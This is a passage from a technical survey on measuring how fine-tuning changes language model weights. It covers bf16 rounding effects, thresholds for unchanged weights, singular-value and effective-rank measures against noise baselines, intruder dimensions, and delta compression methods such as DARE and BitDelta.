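Wang's layer averages give every array equal weight, so a normalisation vector with 4,096 entries counts as much as an MLP matrix with 58.7 million. If the two normalisation vectors in a Llama layer didn't change at all, the seven matrices would need an average relative change of 0.058 to produce a layer average of 0.045. For a whole layer, it is better to divide the sum of the deltas' squared norms by the sum of the base weights' squared norms, then take the square root.

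### Why small updates disappear in bf16

The fraction of weights that changed depends heavily on the number format. Bf16 divides the interval between neighbouring powers of two into 128 equal steps. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where each step is 0.00012. Saving a weight in bf16 rounds it to the nearest step, so a change of less than 0.00006 is lost, while a change of 0.00007 is saved as 0.00012.

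| Weight near | Step between bf16 values | Smallest move that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | 0.00000024 |

Zhu and colleagues point out that the step from one storable value to the next is always between 0.39 and 0.78 percent of the weight. Scaling a whole model by 0.1 percent would therefore leave every stored weight unchanged.

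When the training software keeps a float32 copy of the weights, steps too small to change a bf16 value can still add up over a run. In their own RL experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 with AdamW, an optimiser that usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. At that rate, a weight near 0.02 needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes, and a weight near 0.3 needs about 1,000. Their standard runs lasted only 150 to 320 steps. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights began to change.

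The changed fraction also depends on the size of the base model's weights, so identical updates can produce very different fractions in two models. Suppose training moves every weight by 0.00002. Only weights smaller in magnitude than about 0.008 will change in the saved file. If the base weights follow a bell curve, 30 percent of them will change with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 57 percent with a standard deviation of 0.01.

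### Two tests for an unchanged weight

Researchers also disagree about when to count a weight as unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treat two bf16 values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. This test detects every stored change to weights above about 0.002 in magnitude, because adjacent bf16 values in that range are at least 0.000015 apart.

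For weights below 0.002, the steps are smaller than the tolerance, so the test can miss real changes. A weight near 0.001 can move by one step unnoticed, and one near 0.0001 can move by 20 steps, almost 10 percent of its value. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a change of about 134 steps, but the test counts it as unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried smaller tolerances, and their results show how much the choice matters. Using a tolerance of 0.00000001 is very close to testing for exact equality. The table converts their numbers to the fraction of weights that changed.

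| Model after RL or preference training | Changed, tolerance 0.00001 | Changed, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 19.2% | 47.6% |
| Eurus-7b-kto | 4.0% | 28.2% |

The looser tolerance makes Eurus-7b-kto look almost unchanged and reverses the order of the DeepSeek and Math-Shepherd models. The gap also implies that at least 24 percent of the weights in Eurus-7b-kto are smaller than about 0.002, because a stored change of 0.00001 or less is possible only in a weight that small.

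Zhu and colleagues use a relative test instead. They count a weight as unchanged if

abs(w′ − w) ≤ 0.001 × max(abs(w), abs(w′))

Apart from numbers too small to matter here, two different bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39 percent of the larger one, so the test is equivalent to checking whether the stored values are identical. Zhu and colleagues also argue that an absolute tolerance can count too many changes. Their example is 1024.001 and 1024.002, which both round to 1024 in bf16. Neither number exists in bf16, so when both checkpoints are in that format, an absolute tolerance can only count too few changes.

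For two bf16 files, a plain equality check gives the fraction of weights that changed. A float32 file still needs to be rounded to bf16 before the relative test, because rounding alone can change a weight by up to 0.39 percent, well above the test's limit of 0.1 percent.

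## Measuring the shape of a change with singular values

Two deltas of the same size can have very different shapes. People use the singular value decomposition (SVD) to describe the shape in two ways that are easy to confuse. They either decompose the delta ΔW, or decompose the base matrix W and the tuned matrix W′ separately and compare the results.

In the 2×2 example from the first section, ΔW has one non-zero singular value, 0.05. The singular values of W are 0.447 and 0.224, and those of W′ are 0.461 and 0.255. Both have changed, and one cannot tell from these four numbers alone that ΔW has rank one.

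Confusing the two analyses can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) examined a published argument that post-training is superficial because the effective rank of W, a count of its important directions, barely changes. Adding a random update of the same size also barely changed that rank, even though one such update cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60 to 5 percent.

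### Counting the directions in a delta

The squared singular values of ΔW add up to its squared Frobenius norm, or energy. Direction i therefore has a share pᵢ = σᵢ²/(sum of all σⱼ²) of the energy. The table applies the usual measures to two invented sets of singular values with equal norms.

| Measure | Formula | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √(sum of σᵢ²) | 1 | 1 |
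| Exact rank | number of non-zero σᵢ | 4 | 4 |
| Energy in the top k directions, k = 1, 2, 3 | p₁ + … + pₖ | 81%, 90%, 99% | 25%, 50%, 75% |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k that reaches 90% | 2 | 4 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−sum of qᵢ log qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ/(sum of all σⱼ) | 3.1 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 1/(sum of pᵢ²) | 1.5 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 1.2 | 4 |

The energy curve plots the energy in the top k directions against k. It is a straight line for the flat set and rises steeply at first for the concentrated one. The measures all give the same value for the flat set, but they range from 1.2 to 4 for the concentrated set because they weight the strongest direction differently.

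Exact rank is the least informative measure for a real delta. Rounding makes almost every computed singular value slightly larger than zero, so software counts only those above a tolerance, and the resulting rank depends on that tolerance. Altaf notes that Mukherjee and colleagues called their updates nearly full-rank without stating the tolerance.

"Effective rank" also has more than one definition. Some people compute the entropy from the energy shares pᵢ instead of qᵢ, which gives 1.9 instead of 3.1 for the concentrated set. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) reports a "top-k norm share", which is the square root of the energy share, so an energy share of 81 percent is a norm share of 90 percent.

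A delta's effective rank can't exceed its exact rank but can be far lower, so a low effective rank is weak evidence of the rank chosen for training. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model RoBERTa-base with LoRA at rank 768. With the scaling constant α fixed at 8, the deltas' effective rank stayed below 50, compared with more than 400 for full fine-tuning. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a similar gap in RL on Qwen3-8B, where raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 increased effective rank only modestly.

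### Comparing a delta with random noise

A matrix of pure noise also has a largest singular value. If the entries of an m by n matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, this value is close to

s(√m + √n)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with s = 0.0001, this edge is 0.0001 × (64 + 64) = 0.0128. The Frobenius norm is 0.41, so the strongest direction holds only 0.1 percent of the energy. The stable rank of noise is close to mn/(√m + √n)², which here is 1,024, a quarter of the maximum. For a 14,336 by 4,096 MLP matrix, it is 42 percent of the maximum. Because the noise value varies with matrix shape, a fair comparison between modules requires dividing each stable rank by its noise value.

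Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of Qwen2.5-0.5B as the noise baseline. The table gives averages over the model's attention and MLP matrices, as fractions of the maximum rank.

| Measure | SFT delta | Noise | Base weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 0.846 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 0.590 |
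| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 0.178 |

The SFT delta looks almost like noise by the simplest count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. It has a few strong directions, the top one holding 4.2 percent of the energy on average, and many weak ones that together hold most of the energy. A paper that calls fine-tuning deltas high-rank and another that calls them concentrated can therefore both be right.

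To look for structure in a particular delta, one can use its RMS change as s and list the singular values above the edge. In the 4,096 by 4,096 example, a singular value of 0.05 would be four times the edge, even though its direction would hold only about 1.5 percent of the energy. Strong directions raise the RMS change, so this edge is slightly too high. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) describes ways to estimate the noise level instead by fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the distribution of singular values for pure noise, to the bulk of the singular values.

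### Why the noise edge is only a guide

*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) models a delta as a low-rank part that carries the task plus a remainder that behaves like independent noise. Real deltas don't fit this assumption exactly. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of outer products of input and error vectors. Entries in the same column share an input and entries in the same row share an error, so they are correlated regardless of the text's content. In Altaf's experiments, training Qwen2.5-0.5B on Wikipedia articles with shuffled words gave a stable rank of 0.042, less than half that of the SFT delta. Structure above the edge is therefore not evidence that the model learned something meaningful, let alone that someone tampered with it.

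Uneven update sizes also produce large singular values, even when the entries are independent. In the earlier example, one row of a query matrix changed ten times as much as the others, and its norm is 0.064. The largest singular value can't be smaller than the norm of any row, so here it is at least five times the edge. A useful control is to randomize the sign of every entry and recompute the largest singular value. This keeps the size of every entry in place but destroys any pattern in the signs. In this example the outlier would remain, which shows that it comes from the uneven sizes.

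Rounding also adds a noise matrix to the difference. For weights near 0.02, rounding both checkpoints to bf16 produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.00005 in the difference. The edge for these errors is 0.0064, half the edge in the example. Altaf calls this level the rounding floor and reports how many singular values exceed it. This estimate of the floor is too high when weights barely move, because both checkpoints then often store the same value and the difference is exactly zero. Rounding may account for many of the singular values above 1 percent of the largest in three bf16 deltas, those of Qwen2.5-1.5B's instruct version and of the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 1B.

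An ordinary shape doesn't show that two checkpoints are related, either. Altaf subtracted the main release of the OLMo 2 1B base from the SFT model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. The stable rank of this meaningless difference was 0.077 of the maximum, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real SFT delta, compared with 0.336 for noise.

*Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) applies a noise edge to optimiser updates, but warns that the edge doesn't separate signal from noise exactly and that directions below it may still be useful. Nearly every trained delta will exceed noise, so the stable rank or top singular value of a known clean fine-tune is a stricter reference.

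### Comparing singular values before and after training

The simplest comparison of W with W′ is the ratio of matching singular values, σ′ᵢ/σᵢ. The ratios in the 2×2 example are 1.03 and 1.14. He and Cao plot them for every layer, and a constant ratio suggests that training scaled the whole matrix. (They found nearly constant ratios after post-training.) Zhu and colleagues summarise the shift in one number,

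‖σ′ − σ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ and σ′ are the lists of singular values. In the example it is 6.8 percent. It can never exceed the relative change, which is 10 percent here, and is usually far smaller.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, use a calculation that helps explain why. With U and V holding the output and input singular vectors of W as columns, they compute

P = UᵀΔWV

Each diagonal entry of P changes the strength of one of the base matrix's directions. An off-diagonal entry links the input direction of one to the output direction of another. If W is not square, part of ΔW can also lie outside the directions in U and V. The energies of the diagonal part, the off-diagonal part and the part outside U and V add up to the energy of ΔW.

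For a small update, the singular values mostly depend on the diagonal of P. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the diagonal has 4,096 of the 16.8 million entries and would hold only about 0.02 percent of a random update's energy. Almost any small update therefore leaves the singular values nearly unchanged. Qi and colleagues found a cosine similarity above 0.9999 between the singular values before and after every training stage they studied, but this alone is weak evidence about what training did, partly because cosine similarity is unaffected by uniform scaling. Their tests of models with the diagonal part removed are stronger evidence about its role.

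### Why subspaces are safer than single vectors

A tiny change to a matrix can rotate individual singular vectors by a large angle. Take a 2×2 base matrix with 1.00 and 0.99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The relative change is 1 percent, but the singular vectors rotate by 32 degrees. If the diagonal is 1.00 and 0.50, the same addition rotates them by only about 1 degree.

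When two singular values are nearly equal, the matrix stretches every direction in the plane of their singular vectors by almost the same amount. A small change to the matrix can then greatly alter which two vectors the SVD returns, even if the plane itself hardly moves. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the leading k singular vectors is therefore better than comparing individual vectors.

Principal angles measure how far one subspace has turned from another. Let the columns of Uₖ and U′ₖ be the leading k left singular vectors (the output directions) of W and W′. The cosines of the k principal angles are the singular values of UₖᵀU′ₖ. If all the angles are zero, the subspaces are the same, even if the vectors within them have changed order or sign. The same calculation works for the input directions.

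Zhu and colleagues use Wedin's theorem to bound the largest angle θ:

sin θ ≤ σ₁(ΔW) / (σₖ(W) − σₖ₊₁(W))

For the diagonal matrix with entries 1.00 and 0.50, with k = 1, the bound is 0.01/0.50 = 0.02, or about 1 degree. For entries 1.00 and 0.99, it is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which allows any angle. Real matrices are closer to the second case. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, found that the largest singular value of the LoRA delta was at least half the gap in all 9,840 scans.

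Subspaces are thus safer to compare than single vectors, but not completely stable. If the cutoff k falls between two nearly equal singular values, one angle can be large even though little has changed. It helps to try several values of k and to report the average squared cosine along with the largest angle. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space, this average is about k/m, or 1.6 percent when k is 64 and m is 4,096.

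### The intruder-dimension test

An intruder dimension is a leading singular vector of W′ that resembles no singular vector of W. Shuttleworth and colleagues found many in models tuned with LoRA and almost none in fully fine-tuned models. They take the top k singular vectors of W′, usually ten, and calculate the cosine of each with every singular vector of W. A vector is an intruder if its highest cosine is below a threshold ε. The count depends on k and ε, so a count reported without them can't be compared with another. Xie and Alanwar use ε = 0.5 and report that few vectors qualify when ε is below about 0.15.

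An SVD can return a singular vector with either sign, as long as the paired singular vector flips too. The formula in Shuttleworth and colleagues' paper uses the plain cosine, so code that follows it literally could count an unchanged vector as an intruder because its sign flipped. Xie and Alanwar avoid this by taking the absolute value of the cosine.

An intruder can lie within the space that the base's singular vectors span because, as Shuttleworth and colleagues show, a vector can have a low cosine with every member of a set that spans the whole space. An equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. An equal mixture of five has a cosine of 0.45 with each, so a rotation among five directions with nearly equal singular values could create an "intruder" at ε = 0.5. To check for this, one can add up the squared cosines with the leading base vectors,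 for example the first 64, and take the square root. The result is 1 for a mixture of those vectors and about 0.125 for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

The test can also miss a concentrated change. Xie and Alanwar added artificial deltas of equal norm to Qwen matrices. A single randomly placed direction produced an intruder in every layer once it was strong enough, at about the strength they had predicted from the base's singular values. An equally strong change aligned with the base's leading directions never produced one.

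Decomposing W′ instead of ΔW can also miss a weak edit. A rank-one edit of strength 0.1 to the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would be about eight times the noise edge of ΔW. But if the base weights have an RMS of 0.01, the largest singular value of W would be about 1.28 even if W were pure noise, so the edit would be unlikely to appear among the leading singular vectors of W′. Decomposing ΔW is therefore the more sensitive way to look for small edits, provided that the base is the right one.

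### Computing the decompositions

The work for a full SVD of an m × n matrix grows roughly with mn × min(m, n), so doubling both dimensions takes eight times as long. By this formula, the MLP matrices account for more than 80 percent of the work in Llama-3.1-8B. Decomposing the whole model is likely to take hours on an ordinary processor and considerably less on a GPU. Computing the singular values without the vectors takes less computation.

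Many measures don't need the full SVD. Stable rank needs only the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value, which can be found by repeatedly multiplying a vector by ΔW and its transpose. The participation ratio equals ‖ΔW‖⁴/‖ΔWᵀΔW‖², so it needs no SVD.

A truncated SVD computes only the leading k directions. The randomised version multiplies ΔW by slightly more than k random vectors, finds perpendicular directions that span the results, projects ΔW onto them, and decomposes the much smaller matrix this produces. A few extra multiplications by ΔW and its transpose improve the accuracy, which matters when the singular values decline slowly. A truncated SVD is enough to compute the first part of an energy curve, because the Frobenius norm already gives the total energy, and to compute principal angles between leading subspaces.

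Computing the entropy effective rank requires every singular value. In practice, computing the 90 percent energy rank does too when the delta has a long tail. Altaf's SFT delta, for example, needed more than half of all directions to reach 90 percent. The intruder test requires only the leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix W′, but all those of the base matrix W. One full decomposition of the base model can be reused for every model derived from it.

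### Which measure to use

*Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of image models for satellite data, separately examines how much the weights changed, how many directions the change involved, and whether the leading directions were preserved. Relative change measures the first, and the table lists measures for the other two.

| Question | Measure | Singular values or vectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do a few directions dominate the change? | Energy curve and stable rank, beside noise | Leading values of ΔW |
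| How many directions take part, including weak ones? | Entropy effective rank, beside noise | All values of ΔW |
| Does any direction stand out? | Noise edge, with the sign-flip control | Leading values of ΔW |
| Did training rescale the matrix? | Ratios of matching singular values | Leading values of W and W′ |
| Did the leading directions turn? | Principal angles at several k | Leading vectors of W and W′ |
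| Is there a new direction among the strongest? | Intruder test, with the subspace check | All vectors of W, leading vectors of W′ |

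## How far full supervised fine-tuning moves the weights

Full supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can change every weight, so the size of the delta depends mostly on the learning rate, the number of training steps and the optimiser. Most developers use AdamW. At each step, it divides a running average of a weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size, then multiplies the result by the learning rate. This ratio is seldom much larger than 1, so a single step rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate, however large the gradient is.

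### An estimate from the learning rate

Suppose the learning rate starts at 0.00001 and falls linearly to zero over 3,000 steps. The changes to a weight add up if every step pushes it in the same direction, but mostly cancel if the directions are random.

| | All steps agree | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Total movement | peak rate × steps/2 | peak rate × √(steps/3) |
| In this example | 0.015 | 0.00032 |
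| Relative to a weight of 0.02 | 75% | 1.6% |
| Effect of doubling the steps | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| Effect of doubling the rate | × 2 | × 2 |

This is only an illustration. Real steps partly agree in direction, so the true movement usually lies between the two columns. The columns differ by a factor of almost 50, so even a fully documented recipe gives only a rough idea of how large the delta should be.

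AdamW usually also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A typical decay constant of 0.1 would shrink all weights by a total of 0.15 percent over the run above.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four different amounts of mathematical data, keeping the setup the same.

| Training examples | Mean absolute change | Mean singular value of the delta |
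|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.018 |
| 300,000 | 0.00105 | 0.055 |
| 5 million | 0.00149 | 0.097 |
| 14 million | 0.00215 | 0.127 |

If the base weights have an RMS of 0.02 and the changes follow a bell curve, the change relative to the base weights rises from about 3 percent to 13 percent. With 140 times as much data, the weights moved only 4.4 times as far. They would have moved 12 times as far if the updates had random signs and the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, so later updates probably undid part of the earlier ones.

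The mean singular value grew by a factor of 7, more than the Frobenius norm did. Scaling up a weight difference would multiply both measures by the same factor. For a given Frobenius norm, the mean singular value is higher when the singular values are closer to equal, so the longer runs probably also spread the change over more directions.

### Changes between released base and instruct models

Wang compared the base and instruct versions of eight recent models and three older ones. The values below are averages over layers, and the last column gives the conflicting averages from a later table in the paper.

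| Model | Average relative change | Range over layers | Later table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.122 |
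| Llama-2-7B (older) | 0.052 | | |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 (older) | 0.140 | | |
| Gemma-1-2B (older) | 0.610 | | |

In the table, some ordinary instruct models moved more than 20 times as far from their base weights as others. The table doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because many of these releases combine it with preference training or reinforcement learning. The smallest changes in particular are uncertain, since the second value for Mistral-7B-v0.3 lies outside the range that the main table gives for its layers.

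Wang suggests that smaller models, heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback and earlier release dates are associated with larger changes, but warns that the models also differ in architecture and data. The smallest Qwen2.5 model changed three to four times as much as the two larger ones. Developers often train small models at higher learning rates, which could explain the difference even if size has no direct effect. Release date doesn't reliably predict the amount of change either. The newer Mistral and Gemma models changed much less than the older ones, but Llama 3.1 changed about as much as Llama 2, and Llama 3.2 changed more.

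The value for Gemma 1 is hard to explain as light fine-tuning. If the base and fine-tuned weights have equal norms, it corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.81. Wang's averages count all arrays equally, so a few small arrays may account for part of the value. The published base may also not be the immediate parent. A reader who finds a similar value should check both possibilities before calling it suspicious or ordinary.

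Models whose weights changed more also tended to gain more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.82 across the eight recent models. The three models that changed least gained nothing or lost up to 2 points, while Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama 3.2 models gained 5 to 9. Eight models are too few to support a general rule, and Wang notes that instruction tuning doesn't aim to raise MMLU scores.

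Layers with similar relative changes can also differ greatly in how much the change affects the model's predictions. In Llama-3.2-1B, all layers had relative changes between 0.12 and 0.17. Wang replaced the instruct version's layers with their base counterparts, one at a time, and measured the next-token loss on Wikipedia text. Replacing the last layer raised the loss by about 2.8 nats, while replacing any one layer from the third to the fifteenth made almost no difference.

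### Why SFT deltas are hard to store at low rank

If an SFT delta had only a few important directions, one could save space by storing two thin matrices, as LoRA does. Wang tested this on the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 3B and 7B. For each matrix, Wang looked for the lowest rank r that satisfied

‖ΔW − ΔWᵣ‖ / ‖ΔW‖ ≤ 0.05

where ΔWᵣ keeps only the r strongest directions. The thin matrices took up 18 to 22 percent more space on average than the full weights, and they saved space in only one of 88 layers.

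The paper's "95% reconstruction" allows an error of 5 percent of the norm, which is 0.25 percent of the energy, so the stored directions must hold 99.75 percent of the energy, not 95 percent. The thin matrices save space only if r is less than half the maximum rank for a square matrix, or less than 78 percent of it for a 14,336 by 4,096 matrix. Wang's result is therefore consistent with Altaf's SFT delta, which needed 54 percent of its directions to reach just 90 percent of the energy.

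Rounding also makes the test harder to pass. Saving a model in bf16 adds an error of about 0.15 percent of the weights' norm. If the relative change is 1.5 percent, as in Qwen2.5-7B, that error is about 10 percent of the delta, twice the test's limit. Even an update with a true rank of 16 would then need far more than 16 directions to pass. The test therefore shows that storing these deltas accurately takes many directions, but not that SFT needs that many to change the model's behaviour.

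### He and Cao's two regularities

He and Cao reported two patterns in the singular value decompositions of base and post-trained models. The first is that, within each model, the ratios σ′ᵢ/σᵢ were nearly the same for all layers and modules, except for the smallest singular values. The table gives the range of the average ratio over the seven modules.

| Comparison | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with its base | 0.999 |
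| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base | 0.995–0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its base | 0.902–0.910 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with its base | 0.902–0.908 |
| Control: Qwen2.5-1.5B with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.63–0.73 |

Models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had ratios between 0.95 and 1.00, except in the output projection, where they were much higher.

The output and input singular vectors also appear to rotate together. U and V hold these vectors for the base matrix, U′ and V′ hold them for the tuned matrix, and UᵀU′ and VᵀV′ describe the two rotations. He and Cao found the two rotations nearly identical after post-training, but less closely matched between the general and Math base models of Qwen2.5. They concluded that post-training scales each matrix and applies a shared rotation, and that this rotation encodes most of what the model learned.

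The two models in this control differ by continued pretraining, so their weights are much farther apart than those of any base and instruct pair in the table. A better control would be a random change of the same size as the real delta, because some of the pattern could arise just because the change is small.

### How much follows from the small size of the change

The ratios of fine-tuned to base singular values are close to 1 mostly because the weight changes are small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with an RMS weight of 0.02, a typical singular value is around 1.3. A random change with an RMS of 0.0003 shifts it by only about 0.0003, so almost every ratio would round to 1.000. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) likewise reports shifts of at most 0.005 in the singular values of the query, key and value matrices, and describes them as resembling noise.

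*Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) explains that random noise tends to raise singular values, so a consistent fall below 1 needs another explanation. Weight decay lowers all singular values by the same factor, and in the example run above it would give a ratio of 0.9985. Weight decay could therefore explain the ratios for Qwen2.5-14B and perhaps Llama-3.1-8B. Reaching 0.90 would take about 70 times as much decay, so the scaling in the two Math models is a real finding and probably has another cause.

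*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning changed the singular values of most vision models very little, but rescaled them much more strongly in some models pretrained on both images and text.

A factor of 0.90 is also a relative change of 10 percent by itself, which can hide everything else in the delta. To separate the two, one can compute the best-fitting factor

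c = (sum of all wᵢⱼw′ᵢⱼ) / (sum of all wᵢⱼ²)

and then measure W′ − cW instead of W′ − W.

The matched rotations follow almost entirely from the small size of the change. Let P = UᵀΔWV, as in the previous section. When σᵢ and σⱼ are close but ΔW is small compared with the gap between them, both rotations between directions i and j are approximately

(Pᵢⱼ + Pⱼᵢ) / (2(σⱼ − σᵢ))

while the difference between them is approximately

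(Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

The rotations can be large because their denominator, the gap σⱼ − σᵢ, is tiny, but the mismatch stays small because its denominator is the sum of the singular values.

A 2×2 example shows that the match persists even when the rotation is too large for these approximations. Adding 0.02 to only the top-right entry of the earlier matrix, which has 1.00 and 0.99 on its diagonal, is an asymmetric relative change of 1.4 percent. It rotates the output vectors by 31.4 degrees and the input vectors by 32.0, a difference of only 0.6 degrees, even though the matrix was never trained.

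He and Cao also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B themselves and found both patterns at the end of each of five passes through the data. They observed that the directions with the largest singular values rotate least. Both findings are what one would expect if small changes to the weights produce the patterns, the second because the gaps between the largest singular values tend to be wider.

Their strongest evidence that the rotation is meaningful comes from replacing the input vectors of the tuned attention matrices with those of the base. Accuracy fell to 0 percent on every benchmark. Applying the output vectors' rotation to the base's input vectors restored accuracy, for example to 84.5 percent on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, compared with 85.1 percent originally.

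The same replacement would badly distort a matrix even after a meaningless change. In the 2×2 example, it pairs each output vector with an input vector that is off by 32 degrees, which changes the matrix by about 55 percent. The collapse shows that singular vectors from two decompositions can't be mixed, but it is little evidence of what training stored in them.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why fine-tuning would change weights mainly through rotations. For a learning rate η, it puts the squared size of a rotation at order η² and that of a direct change to the singular values at order η, which would make rotations much smaller changes. But if the singular values change by an amount proportional to η, the squared size of that change is also of order η², so rotations are not smaller by the claimed factor.

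Matched rotations are a sign that two matrices are close, and He and Cao suggest using them as a fingerprint of a model's origin. The fingerprint is easy to remove, although they argue that nobody could do so without destroying the model. Shuffling the entries of an MLP's wide vector leaves the model's function intact but breaks the match, because it changes only one set of singular vectors in each matrix.

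### How much of an SFT delta a model needs

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tested how much of an SFT delta they could delete. Their method, DARE, sets a random share p of the delta's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, one entry in ten survives and becomes ten times as large. The models they tested kept most of their performance at this level, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, tolerated p = 0.99. Most entries of the deltas were within 0.002 of zero. (The method failed on the much larger deltas left by continued pretraining.)

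DARE works because each output of a matrix is a sum over thousands of inputs. Deleting entries at random removes a share p of the delta's contribution on average, and rescaling restores it. The remaining error is random and partly cancels across the sum. *DARE the Extreme* (2024) shows that this error can grow in proportion to 1/√(1 − p), and reports worse performance at high p. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) similarly argues that the approximate change in loss averages out because the deleted entries are chosen at random.

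Yu and colleagues found that dropping 30 or 40 percent of the entries without rescaling the rest noticeably hurt performance. Similarly, Bandarkar and colleagues had to keep at least 70 percent of the updates when they reverted rows without rescaling. DARE scales up the surviving entries to compensate for the ones it removes, so it is misleading to say that 90 percent of an SFT delta is unnecessary.

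DARE also has a large effect on a delta profile. At p = 0.9, the fraction of weights that differ from the base drops to about 10 percent, while the norm of the delta grows by a factor of √10, so a relative change of 1.5 percent becomes 4.7 percent. At p = 0.99, it becomes 15 percent. In both cases the model behaves much as before. People often use DARE when merging models, so a profile like this can have a harmless origin.

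*BitDelta* (2024) reduces each entry of the weight change to its sign, with one shared scale for each matrix. The scale starts at the mean absolute change, and a short training step then adjusts it to match the original fine-tune's outputs. Scores on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, were within 1 to 2 points of the original fine-tune's. If the entries of a weight change follow a bell curve, the one-bit version has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original change, so it preserves most of the direction.

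If a fine-tuned model keeps its test score after part of the delta is removed, that means little unless the base does badly on the same test. Wang replaced all 32 layers of Mistral-7B-v0.3's instruct version with the base's, and its MMLU score rose slightly, from 61.1 to 61.5. Judged by MMLU alone, almost the entire delta would seem redundant. But while the resulting model still wrote coherent text, it tended to continue the prompt instead of following the instruction.

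Li and colleagues found that deltas from more extensive fine-tuning are much harder to compress. The mean absolute change in the weights was 0.002 to 0.004 in the recent models they studied, compared with mostly under 0.0008 in the models that other researchers had used to develop earlier compression methods. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on 14 million mathematical examples. The base model scores so low on GSM8K that the test clearly shows how much of the delta's effect survives compression.

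| Version | Share of original delta size | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 5.5% |
| Random pruning | 1/8 | 9.7% |
| BitDelta | 1/16 | 39.2% |
| Strongest singular directions | 1/8 | 69.8% |
| D-QRELO | 1/8 | 84.8% |
| Full delta | 1 | 88.9% |

The comparison may be unfair to BitDelta, because Li and colleagues seem to have left out the step that adjusts its scales. Its scores are identical to those of plain one-bit rounding on all 12 tests they report for five models. Their method, D-QRELO, reduces the delta to signs and a scale, then stores the strongest singular directions of the remaining error. It lost 6 percent of performance on average across the five models, so even these larger deltas contain considerable redundancy.

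## Which layers and modules change most

Many people believe that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's last layers. They act on this belief when they freeze the lower layers, give them smaller learning rates or add LoRA adapters only near the output. The belief comes largely from studies of BERT, an early transformer trained to predict hidden words. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) cites Merchant and colleagues, who tracked BERT's activations during fine-tuning in 2020 and found that activations changed more in later layers.

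Activations, the vectors that the layers produce when the model reads a text, can change more in layers closer to the output without the weights doing the same. The weight changes in released models mostly follow a different pattern across layers.

### How equal weight changes add up in the activations

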